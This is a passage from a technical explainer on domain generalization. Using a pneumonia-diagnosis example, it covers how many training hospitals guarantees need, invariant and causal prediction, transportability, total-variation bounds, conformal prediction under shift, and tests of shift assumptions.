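The figure of 59 applies to a predictor that the developers fixed beforehand. If they use the hospitals to choose among 1,000 predictors, one of them may look good at all ten by luck. The chance that at least one predictor that is bad in a share $\gamma$ of hospitals passes at all $n$ hospitals tested is at most $1{,}000\,(1-\gamma)^n$. With ten hospitals, the limit rises from 26% to 63%, and getting it down to 5% takes 194 hospitals. Alternatively, the developers can choose the predictor using some hospitals and test it on 59 others.

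Most hypothesis classes are infinite, so counting predictors does not work for them. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork and colleagues replace the count with what they call the domain shattering dimension. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that some predictor in the class has reasonably low error in every domain of the population. Their method picks the predictor that minimizes the highest error at any training hospital.

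The dimension depends on an error limit $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. A set of hospitals is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ at every hospital in the first group and above $\tau$ at every hospital in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

Suppose each rule predicts pneumonia when a blood marker exceeds a cut-off $t$, the limit is 25%, and the margin is 5 points. At hospital 1, 30% of patients are sick with markers between 20 and 30. At hospital 2, 15% are sick with markers between 10 and 20, and another 15% are healthy with markers between 30 and 40. All other patients are either healthy with markers below 10 or sick with markers above 40, so the four cut-offs below classify them correctly.

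| Cut-off $t$ | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% (good) | 15% (good) |
| 20 | 0% (good) | 30% (bad) |
| 30 | 30% (bad) | 30% (bad) |
| 40 | 30% (bad) | 15% (good) |

All four combinations occur, so the two hospitals are shattered. The developers cannot infer from a rule's success at one hospital whether it succeeds at the other. If they accepted errors of up to 35%, no rule would be bad at either hospital, so the dimension for these two hospitals would be zero and the developers could pick any rule without data.

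With $D$ for the dimension, the method's guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the share of bad hospitals is at most a constant times

$$\frac{D\,(\ln n)^2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so it can't provide a percentage for a safety claim, but it does show that the number of hospitals must grow roughly in proportion to the dimension. A matching lower bound applies to a slightly larger family of hospitals and a somewhat stricter error limit. Its proof implies that limiting bad hospitals to 5% requires at least 1.25 training hospitals per unit of dimension.

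Developers need the assumption of a universally good predictor only if they want to promise in advance that their search will succeed. The underlying inequality covers every predictor in the class whose error is below $\tau-\alpha$ at all the sampled hospitals, so developers who have found such a predictor get the guarantee whether or not a universally good one exists. The guarantee still requires the hospitals to be drawn at random.

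The threshold rules have VC dimension 1, yet they shattered two hospitals. Dwork and colleagues show that a smaller margin allows more hospitals to be shattered. At an error limit of 30%, their construction has four shattered hospitals for a margin of 1 percentage point and seven for a margin of 0.1 points. But for a class of VC dimension $v$, the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times $v\ln(1/\alpha)$. So any class that can be learned in a single hospital can also be learned across a population of hospitals, given enough of them.

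For a large neural network, that limit is too high to be useful. The actual dimension may be much lower, because it also depends on how alike the hospitals are. If the hospitals fall into five groups, and no predictor's error differs by more than $\alpha/2$ between a hospital and a typical member of its group, the dimension is at most five. This holds even if the developers don't know the groups. But they need some idea of the dimension to know how many hospitals to recruit, and Dwork and colleagues concede that the dimension is generally hard to compute.

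### Why unlimited patients do not replace hospitals

Suppose 55% of hospitals diagnose a certain faint shadow as pneumonia and 45% do not. Unlimited records from one hospital would show exactly what that hospital does, but they would provide only one data point about what most hospitals do. A developer who goes by the majority in a random sample needs about 270 hospitals to be right with 95% probability.

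Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a general lower bound with a construction of this kind. There are $m$ possible inputs, the hypothesis class has a VC dimension of at least $m$, and each domain casts a noisy vote on the labels. The number $h$, between 0 and 1, measures how lopsided the votes are; it is 0.1 for a split of 55 to 45. Given $E$ training domains, at least as many as the VC dimension, and unlimited data from each, every method has some population in which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least

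$$c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. When the votes are close, the square root applies, and halving the excess error takes four times as many domains. When the domains mostly agree, twice as many are enough.

Wang and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks have few domains. No dataset in DomainBed, a widely used collection of seven image datasets, has more than six. They also generated extra domains for one of these datasets, which consists of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with the labels to a different degree in each domain. Standard training reached 67.0% accuracy in the test domain with 4 training domains, 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192. The best achievable accuracy is about 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong and the colours in the test domain are uninformative. The test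 domain was a favourable one because it lay in the middle of the range from which the training domains came.

### When simple pooling is nearly optimal

Standard training here means empirical risk minimisation on the pooled data from all hospitals. It ignores which hospital each patient came from, so a method that uses this information might do better.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, study this for the average error over a population of domains. They assume covariate shift. For $n$ hospitals with $m$ patients each, and for typical hypothesis classes, the expected error of pooling exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by an amount that shrinks like

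$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term reflects overfitting to the patients, and the second reflects overfitting to the hospitals. The table leaves out the constants, so its values are meaningful only when compared between rows.

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Total patients | Sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.32 |
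| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.04 |

Having a hundred times as many patients at the same ten hospitals hardly reduces the sum, while spreading the original 10,000 patients over 100 hospitals cuts it to a third. Gouk and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. They prove the same when all domains are within a fixed distance of one another, and when all contain the same kinds of case with bounded density ratios. A method therefore needs some further assumption, such as a causal mechanism that stays the same everywhere, to do substantially better than pooling. Gouk and colleagues advise using a simpler model than one would for a single hospital, because a model can overfit to the sampled hospitals as well as to the sampled patients.

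*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, also supports pooling. It proves that, under some conditions, pooling has an error rate within a logarithmic factor of optimal. Developers don't need to know or estimate how far the target is from the sources. Both results could explain why specialised methods have struggled to beat pooling on benchmarks. But an optimal rate can still mean a large error if no method can do well with the hospitals available.

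Pooling can also be the wrong choice when the guarantee must hold at most hospitals rather than on average. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two predictors. One has an error of 30% at every hospital, and the other has 0% at half the hospitals and 50% at the rest. Pooling selects the second because its average error is 25%, although it exceeds a 30% limit at half the hospitals. Choosing the predictor with the lowest worst-case error gives the first, unless the sample includes no hospital where the second has 50% error. With ten hospitals, the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

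Counting domains is also a quick way to check a published bound. Besides their result on expected error, Gouk and colleagues state a version that holds with confidence $1-\delta$, and Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*. Its allowance for chance is $5\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/(2mn)}$, which depends only on the total number of patients. For a single fixed predictor the other terms vanish, so ten hospitals with a million patients each would give a margin of 0.2 percentage points. That margin cannot be right, because if the predictor fails completely at half of all hospitals and never at the rest, there is a 38% chance that it fails at fewer than five of the ten. The observed failure rate is then at most 40%, while the true rate is 50%. A valid allowance has to shrink with the number of hospitals. The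 result on expected error does not have this problem.

### A promise without a population

A rural clinic may not come from the same population as the training hospitals. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that domains are drawn at random and let an adversary choose both the sources and the target. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, so they offer the conditional one described earlier, which compares the learned predictor with the worst predictor that the source evidence does not rule out.

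Suppose some predictor in the class has an error of at most 5% at every source hospital, and the developers reject every predictor with an error above 10% at any of them. If three predictors remain and would have errors of 4%, 9% and 30% at the clinic, the guaranteed upper bound on error there is 30% plus a small slack $\varepsilon$. If the developers add another source hospital and reject only the third predictor as a result, the bound falls to 9% plus $\varepsilon$.

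The guarantee is useless whenever some predictor that works at all the sources does badly at the target, as in the earlier example of adults and children. This is normal with a flexible class of predictors, because a network that can label unfamiliar images in any way can match the diagnoses at every source and still be wrong on every new kind of image at the clinic. The developers also can't state the guarantee as a percentage, because they can't calculate the worst such predictor's error without diagnoses from the clinic. The guarantee is useful only if someone can argue from medical knowledge that any predictor that works at all the sources will also work at the clinic.

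Any survivor keeps the promise automatically, but finding one can take a lot of data. For $k$ sources and a class of VC dimension $v$, the number of labelled source patients needed in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;k\,\big(v+\ln(1/\delta)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error that some predictor achieves at every hospital, and $\beta$ is the error above which the developers reject a predictor. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 10%, the first factor is 40. With 1,000 hospitals and a VC dimension of 100, the formula then gives about 4.1 million patients. The factor $k$ comes from cases in which each wrong predictor fails at only one hospital, so the developers have to search every hospital thoroughly for the predictors that fail there.

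They can avoid much of this search by keeping predictors that fail at up to a share $\gamma$ of the sources. In the lower bound, this replaces $k$ with

$$B = \left\lfloor \frac{k}{\lfloor \gamma k\rfloor + 1} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The upper bound matches it up to logarithms. The table shows $B$ for a tolerance of 1%.

| Source hospitals $k$ | $B$ at a 1% tolerance |
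|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 99 |

With fewer than 100 hospitals, 1% of them is less than one hospital, so the tolerance doesn't reduce the number of patients. With 1,000 hospitals, it reduces the number from 4.1 million to about 370,000. The guarantee is weaker, though, because more predictors remain and the worst of them may be worse.

The relaxed version also helps when hospitals are drawn from a population. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the number of hospitals is large relative to the domain shattering dimension, every survivor is bad in at most slightly more than a share $\gamma$ of new hospitals. The total number of labelled patients no longer has to grow with the number of hospitals, so a developer can label a few patients at each of many hospitals.

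### A few diagnoses from the clinic

In the worst case, labelled patients from the clinic reduce the source data needed by at most a constant factor until there are on the order of $(v+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them. For a VC dimension of 100 and a slack of 5 points, that is about 41,000 patients, again ignoring constants. With that many, the developers could learn from the clinic alone.

The proof uses a target where the labels are noisy and the right predictor is only slightly more than $\varepsilon$ better than its rivals, so each diagnosis from the clinic gives very little evidence about which predictor is right. If the clinic's sample is too small to identify the right predictor, the developers still have to search the source hospitals almost as thoroughly as before. If a survivor makes no errors at the clinic, wrong predictors are easier to detect, and the threshold falls to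 about 2,100.

This result concerns finding a predictor. Checking a finished one is much cheaper, as the earlier test on 200 of hospital B's patients showed.

### Bounds with a term that nobody can measure

Many published guarantees for new domains avoid both the random draw and the comparison with survivors. They add a term for the distance between the sources and the target instead. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, gives a bound that shows how to read them. For losses between 0 and 1 it has the form

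$$\text{target error} \le \text{observed source error} + \text{sampling term} + 2\sqrt2 \times \text{average distance}.$$

The sampling term shrinks with more source data. The distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence) compares each source with each target, including their labels. It runs from 0 for identical domains to about 0.83 for domains with nothing in common. Zheng acknowledges that nothing can be done about the distance term, because the target data are unavailable during learning.

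So the formula supports only a conditional statement, such as "if the average distance is at most 0.02, this term adds at most 6 percentage points", and whoever makes that statement has to justify the 0.02. Once the distance exceeds about 0.35, the term alone is above 100%, so the bound is vacuous no matter how much source data there is.

Even knowing the distance may not help much. In the earlier outbreak example, the share of sick patients rose from 10% to 40% and nothing else changed. The distance between the two domains is 0.25, which makes the distance term 71 percentage points, but the classifier's error rose by only 3 points. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) argues that, across the theory of distribution shift, bounds that depend on the discrepancy between source and target rarely guarantee high accuracy in the target.

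## Choosing an assumption about which mechanisms change and by how much

Developers sometimes know why hospital B differs from hospital A. For example, B may use a different scanner, while pneumonia affects the lungs the same way at both. They can then assume that certain mechanisms, the processes that produce each variable, stay the same however much the others change. If they don't know what will change, they can assume a limit on the total amount of change.

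### Direct causes as stable predictors

Suppose smoking raises the risk of pneumonia and pneumonia causes coughing. A hospital that hands out cough medicine weakens the link between cough and pneumonia but doesn't change the link between smoking and pneumonia. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) generalise this in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. A label's probabilities given all its direct causes stay the same when other variables change, as long as nothing interferes with the label itself.

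Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for such causes in data from several environments, such as hospitals. For every subset of the inputs, it tests whether the label depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. It reports only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. If the only subset to pass is smoking alone, it reports smoking. If the two hospitals are identical, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method reports nothing. At the 95% level, the chance that it reports an input that is not a cause is at most 5%.

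This confidence level covers the claim about causes. To extend the prediction to hospital B, someone who knows B must confirm that nothing there directly affects the label. If B's doctors use a stricter definition of pneumonia, even a complete list of causes can give wrong predictions. An unrecorded factor that affects both smoking and pneumonia can also make the rule fail.

The method is impractical for images because even 20 inputs have 1,048,576 subsets, and individual pixels do not cause disease. The whole image does cause the label if the label is a radiologist's reading, and that relation stays stable as long as radiologists agree. If the label is a biopsy result, the disease causes both the image and the result.

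### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) try to find stable features in raw images. They test their method on the coloured handwritten digits mentioned earlier. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

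A rule based on colour is right for 85% of the training images on average, while a rule based on the digit's shape cannot exceed 75%. A model trained by empirical risk minimisation on the pooled data therefore relies on colour.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Empirical risk minimisation on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
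| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a feature on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Colour doesn't meet this requirement, because a red image has label 1 with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape does, because a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 75% in both. The method needs a loss that scores probabilities. If the loss counted only wrong answers, colour would also meet the requirement, because "red means 1" would be the best use of colour in both environments.

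Searching over all features and classifiers is very hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a shortcut. They multiply the predictor's output $\Phi$ by a number $w$ and penalise the predictor if moving $w$ away from 1 would reduce the loss $R_e$ in any environment $e$:

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this shortcut can fail even when each image is reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one of its cases, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. We can work this case out using labels of +1 and −1 and squared error. The stable rule ignores colour and predicts 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the shape. Another rule predicts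 the same sign as the stable rule, but with a magnitude of 0.96 when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 when it disagrees. It has no penalty in either environment and a lower training loss than the stable rule (0.32 against 0.36), so the method selects it.

In a new environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the misleading rule has a loss of 0.76 and empirical risk minimisation has a loss of 0.61, while the stable rule's loss is still 0.36. With the 25% label noise of the original experiment, no such misleading rule exists for squared error.

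### Too few environments, or a target too far away

Even without the shortcut, an unstable feature can look stable if there are few training environments. Suppose half the patients at every hospital are sick, and a classifier can use two features. Among the sick, the features average 2 and 1 at hospital 1, and 1 and 2 at hospital 2. Among the healthy, the averages have the opposite sign, and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 among the sick at both hospitals, so a classifier that uses the sum has an error of 1.7% at both. At a third hospital, where the averages among the sick are −1 and −2, its error is 98.3%.

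Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2020) prove that this pattern holds generally when the data are linear combinations of stable and unstable features with bell-curve distributions. If there are more training environments than unstable features, invariant risk minimisation finds the best stable predictor, under mild conditions. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the unstable features satisfies the method's requirement and has a lower training error than the stable one. With 100 unstable features, the guarantee would therefore require at least 101 hospitals.

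When the features combine in non-linear ways, more environments may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features on cases like those in the training data and uses them on all other cases. With 100 unstable features, it can differ from the stable predictor on as few as four training cases in a million, so the difference barely affects the penalty. In a target environment far enough from all the training environments, the predictor behaves like ordinary empirical risk minimisation on almost every case. If the unstable correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error is close to 97.5% or higher. Training environments that cover the range of possible targets would prevent this, but then empirical risk minimisation should do about as well.

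Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between training domains are enough to make empirical risk minimisation nearly invariant. In their coloured-digits experiment, performance improved when they raised the share of images whose colour disagreed with the label from 20% to 50% in one training environment. A simpler explanation is that colour then matches the label in only 70% of the pooled images, which makes it a worse predictor than shape. A single environment with 30% disagreement would have had the same effect. Developers who can choose which hospitals supply their training data should therefore look for ones where the suspected shortcut fails.

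### Marking the mechanisms that may differ

Developers can write down which mechanisms they believe change, instead of searching the data for what is stable. In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) add a marker $S$ that points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between two populations, and call the result a selection diagram. A variable without a marker is assumed to have the same mechanism in both.

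In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and doctors in New York want to know its effect there. Age affects who seeks treatment and who recovers, and treatment affects recovery. The only marker points to age. $P$ denotes probabilities in Los Angeles, $P^*$ denotes probabilities in New York, and $do(x)$ means giving everyone treatment $x$.

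1. Splitting New York by age group $z$ gives $P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid do(x))$.
2. No marker points to recovery, and the marker on age has no influence once we fix age. The effect within each age group is therefore the same in both cities.
3. Treatment does not change anyone's age, so $P^*(z\mid do(x)) = P^*(z)$.

The result combines the trial with New York's age distribution:

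$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Suppose 80% of treated younger patients recover, and 50% of treated older patients do. If 20% of people in Los Angeles are older, the recovery rate there is 74%. If 40% of people in New York are older, the formula gives a rate of 68%.

Now suppose neither study recorded age, but both recorded a language test. In Los Angeles, the people with low scores are exactly the older ones, and in New York 40% of people have low scores. If New York's population is older, the right answer is still 68%. If New York has the same age distribution as Los Angeles but some of its younger people also score low, it is 74%. The recorded data are identical in both cases, so choosing between the two answers requires knowing why the scores differ.

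The same notation describes the earlier shifts between hospitals. Under label shift, a marker points to the disease and an arrow runs from the disease to the X-ray. The classifier's rates of missed cases and false alarms carry over to the new hospital because no marker points to the X-ray. A new scanner adds a marker pointing to the X-ray, so the rates no longer carry over.

For larger diagrams, the derivation uses the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions. Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that these rules are complete for this task, meaning that if the diagram and the data determine a causal effect in the target, the rules will produce a formula for it. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a graphical procedure that also writes out the formula, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives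 a criterion for arbitrary diagrams. When the procedure finds no formula, there are two models that fit the diagram and all the data but imply different effects in the target. More data of the same kind cannot help, but a further assumption, such as a linear effect, or another source population might.

Completeness does not guarantee that the diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the analyst knows, at least qualitatively, where two populations may differ. For the X-ray classifier, that would require input from clinicians and radiographers at both hospitals. An unnecessary marker can only lose information, whereas a missing one can make the formula wrong by any amount. Nothing would carry over between populations if the analyst marked every variable as a precaution.

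### Bounds when exact transfer is impossible

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows that an unrecorded common cause can prevent exact transfer even if the label arises in the same way everywhere. Suppose smoking raises the risk of pneumonia but nobody records it, and hospital A orders a blood test mainly for smokers. Having had the test then predicts pneumonia at A. If hospital B tests everyone, having had the test predicts nothing there, although smoking is just as harmful.

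In such cases the diagram may still limit the error. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) search all targets consistent with the diagram and the source data for the one where a given predictor does worst. Their theorem states that, with unlimited data, the predictor's error on that target is the lowest upper bound that the assumptions allow.

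In one example, ten yes-or-no causes and a hidden factor determine the label. A marker usually reveals the hidden factor. A late symptom takes the label's value in 90% of cases and the marker's value in the rest. In a new domain, the causes and the marker may behave differently, but the label and the symptom are still determined in the same way. The last column of the table follows from this set-up.

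| The rule uses | Error in the two sources | Error in one target | Highest error in any permitted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and marker | 1% and 4% | 49% | 100% |
| Causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Symptom only | 3% and 5% | 4% | 10% |

The rule based on the symptom beats the rule based on causes because the symptom's mechanism cannot change here. Direct causes are the safest inputs only if everything except the label's own mechanism can change.

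Jalaldoust and colleagues estimate the worst case by training neural networks to search for the target domain with the highest error. For the rule that uses the marker, the search found an error of 90%, but the true worst case is 100%, when the marker is always reversed. For the rule that uses the symptom, it found about 5% instead of 10%. An incomplete search underestimates the worst-case error, so its result cannot serve as a guarantee.

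They also applied the search to the coloured digits, where only the colouring may change. The highest errors it found were 95% for empirical risk minimisation, 65% for invariant risk minimisation and 25% for a classifier trained on grey images. Invariant risk minimisation had an error of only 33% in the original test environment, so a single unfavourable test environment may not be the worst one. They then trained a new classifier on the damaging targets the search produced, and its worst error was about 25%.

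Such bounds can also make a few target labels more useful. In an experiment in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, restricting the learner to predictions consistent with the diagram and the sources reduced its error when it had few labelled target cases, but the advantage disappeared when it had more.

### What a very robust agent must have learned

A causal model helps a system adapt. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove, under several conditions, that other biases would not do as well if the system has to cope with a wide enough range of changes.

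- The agent makes a decision that does not affect the environment, as in classification. This excludes most robots and other agents that act on the world.
- The best decision depends on the domain.
- The agent decides optimally after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to zero.
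- The agent's decisions may depend on which intervention took place, so in effect it is told what has changed.

For almost all decision problems that meet these conditions, an observer could reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. The diagram covers every variable that influences the agent's success, including those the agent cannot see.

We can infer probabilities from an agent's decisions. For example, an agent bets on whether a patient is sick, and we don't know the chance $p$ that the patient is sick. We tell the agent that with probability $q$ someone has cured the patient. The chance of sickness is then $(1-q)p$, and an optimal agent stops betting on "sick" when this falls below one half. If the agent switches at $q = 37.5\%$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 80\%$.

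If the agent's decisions are only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall from optimal when that shortfall is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

The theorem does not certify any particular classifier. A network that only has to cope with new scanners may not need a causal model of disease. But a developer who promises good decisions after any change of this kind is also claiming that the system has learned the causal relations. Ordinary training data are often not enough to determine those relations, which is why the data from the earlier outbreak fit two conflicting estimates.

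### A limit on the total change

The simplest limit uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains assign to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B) = \max_E \big|P_A(E) - P_B(E)\big|.$$

"The classifier is wrong" is such an event, so

$$\mathrm{err}_B(h) \le \mathrm{err}_A(h) + \mathrm{TV}(A,B).$$

If the error at A is 5% and the distance is at most 0.10, the error at B is at most 15%. No better bound is possible in general, because B could have the same cases as A except that a tenth, all classified correctly, are replaced by cases the classifier gets wrong. If 5% is only the observed error on 2,000 test patients, replacing it with the exact binomial upper limit of 5.9% raises the bound to 15.9%.

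Real changes rarely fall entirely on cases the classifier tends to get wrong, so the actual error is usually below the bound. For the earlier outbreak, the distance is 0.30 and the bound is 35%, but the actual error was 8%.

The developers cannot get the radius, the largest distance they allow for, from A's data. They could look at how much earlier hospitals differed from one another, but for images this distance is impractical to estimate, and it includes differences in the labels. Someone who knows both sites must therefore judge the radius, or a regulator must set it as the amount of change that a product must withstand. Arjovsky wants assumptions that are approximately true in real problems and still strong enough to be useful. A radius of 0.9 would probably be large enough to be true but too large to be useful. Choosing too small a radius has limited consequences. If the developers assume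 0.10 and the actual distance is 0.25, the error is at most 30%.

Distributionally robust optimisation builds such a limit into training. It chooses the predictor whose highest error over all permitted targets is lowest. With a total variation limit and plain error rates, this has little effect, because every predictor's highest error is its ordinary error plus 10 points (up to a maximum of 100%). The predictor with the lowest ordinary error therefore still minimises the highest error.

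Another version, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest error among the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, its solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the training errors. No weighting helps with the coloured digits, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Jalaldoust and colleagues found that the method had a worst-case error of 90%.

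### Mixtures of the source domains

Suppose hospital B takes over patients from three source hospitals, and its cases and their diagnoses are a mixture of those at the three. The model's error at B is then a weighted average of its errors at the source hospitals. If those are 3%, 5% and 9%, its error at B is at most 9%, whatever the proportions. Referral records could support the assumption that B's cases are such a mixture. If a tenth of B's patients come from elsewhere, the model could be wrong about all of them, so the bound rises to $0.9 \times 9\% + 10\% = 18.1\%$.

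Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Are All Unseen Data Out-of-Distribution?*, propose calling data out-of-distribution only if they lie outside all mixtures of the training domains. They trained networks to tell birds from cats using upright images and images rotated by 60°. Adding training images steadily reduced the error on test images with small rotations, but the error on those with large rotations stayed high and sometimes rose.

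The experiments do not quite match the definition. A mixture of upright images and images rotated by 60° contains no images at 30°, so even a rotation between the two is not a mixture of them. Likewise, a hospital whose scanner settings are halfway between those of two source hospitals is not a mixture of those hospitals. The classifier may work there, but the weighted average does not guarantee it.

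### Known transformations

For rotations, a more suitable assumption is that each domain applies its own transformation to the same underlying cases and leaves the labels unchanged, as Robey, Pappas and Hassani assume in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*. For example, a hospital's choice of tissue stain does not affect whether a cell is cancerous. If a predictor gives the same answer before and after each of these transformations, its error is the same in every domain.

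A predictor that only approximately meets this condition still has a bound on its error. If it is wrong about a transformed case, either it was already wrong about the original or its answer changed. So if $\eta$ is the share of cases where a given transformation changes the answer, the error after that transformation is at most $\mathrm{err}_A(h) + \eta$. With 5% error at A and changed answers in 2% of cases, the bound is 7%. The developers can estimate $\eta$ by transforming A's X-rays, without any data from B.

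An engineer can state the permitted range for a rotation, and a manufacturer may be able to describe how its scanner affects images. For changes with no simple formula, Robey and colleagues train a separate model to imitate the differences between the training domains. The bound then covers only changes that this model reproduces. The bound fails if the transformation changes the label, as when a rotation turns a 6 into a 9. If B differs from A in its patients as well as its scanner, the developers need a second assumption, about the patients.

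### Prediction sets under the same limit

A classifier can also return a set of possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the correct diagnosis at a stated rate, called the coverage. Hospital A could get 90% coverage as follows.

1. Take 999 new patients with confirmed diagnoses. Give each a score of one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis.
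2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, say 0.7.
3. For each later patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%.

If the later patient comes from the same domain, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 900 is at least 90%. This holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets.

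The ranking argument fails at hospital B, but a limit on the total variation distance between the hospitals still limits how often the sets miss the correct diagnosis. The probability of a miss is at most 10% at A, so if the distance is at most 0.10, it is at most 20% at B. Coverage can therefore fall from 90% to 80%. With a radius (the largest distance the developers allow for) of 0.04, they could restore 90% coverage at B by aiming for 94% at A. With a radius of 0.10, they would have to aim for 100%, and the general guarantee would then require sets that contain every diagnosis. If the true distance exceeds the radius, coverage can fall short of 90% by as much as the difference.

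Knowing which mechanism stays fixed can give a much stronger guarantee. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 70% of sick patients and 92.2% of healthy ones. Coverage is 90% when 10% of patients are sick and falls to 83% in the outbreak, when 40% are sick. The total variation limit guarantees only 60%. If label shift holds, hospital A can avoid the loss by calibrating a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using sick patients for one and healthy patients for the other. Coverage is then at least 90% in both groups, so overall coverage stays at least 90% during an outbreak.

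## Testing whether the assumption holds

Developers can check some of these assumptions before hospital B relies on them. The table groups the main assumptions by the data that could disprove them.

| Assumption | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs | Unlabelled X-rays from B |
| Overlap, or a limit on the density ratio | Unlabelled X-rays from B |
| Label shift | Sometimes unlabelled X-rays, otherwise diagnoses from B |
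| Covariate shift | Diagnoses from B |
| Small joint error | Diagnoses from B |
| The hospitals are random draws from one population | Knowledge of how the developers recruited them |
| A mechanism will stay the same next year | Knowledge of the mechanism |

Unlabelled X-rays can show that overlap doesn't hold in any useful form. Suppose none of the 10,000 patients in A's data are children, while 30% of B's patients are. Then, with 95% confidence, children make up less than 0.03% of A's patients in general, so they are at least 1,000 times as common at B. Unlabelled X-rays can sometimes rule out label shift too, because label shift implies that B's X-rays are a mixture of A's sick and healthy ones. If a pattern appears in 2% of A's sick patients and 5% of its healthy ones, its rate at B should be between 2% and 5% under label shift, so a rate of 12% would rule label shift out.

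Under covariate shift, patients with the same input are equally likely to have pneumonia at A and B, so testing for it requires diagnoses from both. In the earlier outbreak, 70% of flagged patients at A had pneumonia, compared with 93% at B. This rules out covariate shift if the flag is the only input. If the input is the whole X-ray, the developers have to group similar images, as the flag does, before they can compare rates, because practically no two X-rays are identical.

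The joint error also depends on B's labels. Once the developers have those labels, they can measure the classifier's error at B directly and no longer need the joint error.

Confirming that inputs are similar is harder than finding a difference. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) point out in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that, even in simple cases, a general test of whether two distributions are close needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. A narrower distance that counts only differences that the hypothesis class can detect needs far fewer samples, but it is intractable to compute for most classes.

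### Why X-rays alone do not reveal the accuracy

Without the assumption, developers cannot, in general, estimate the classifier's accuracy at B from B's X-rays. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this holds even with perfect knowledge of hospital A and of how often each X-ray occurs at B.

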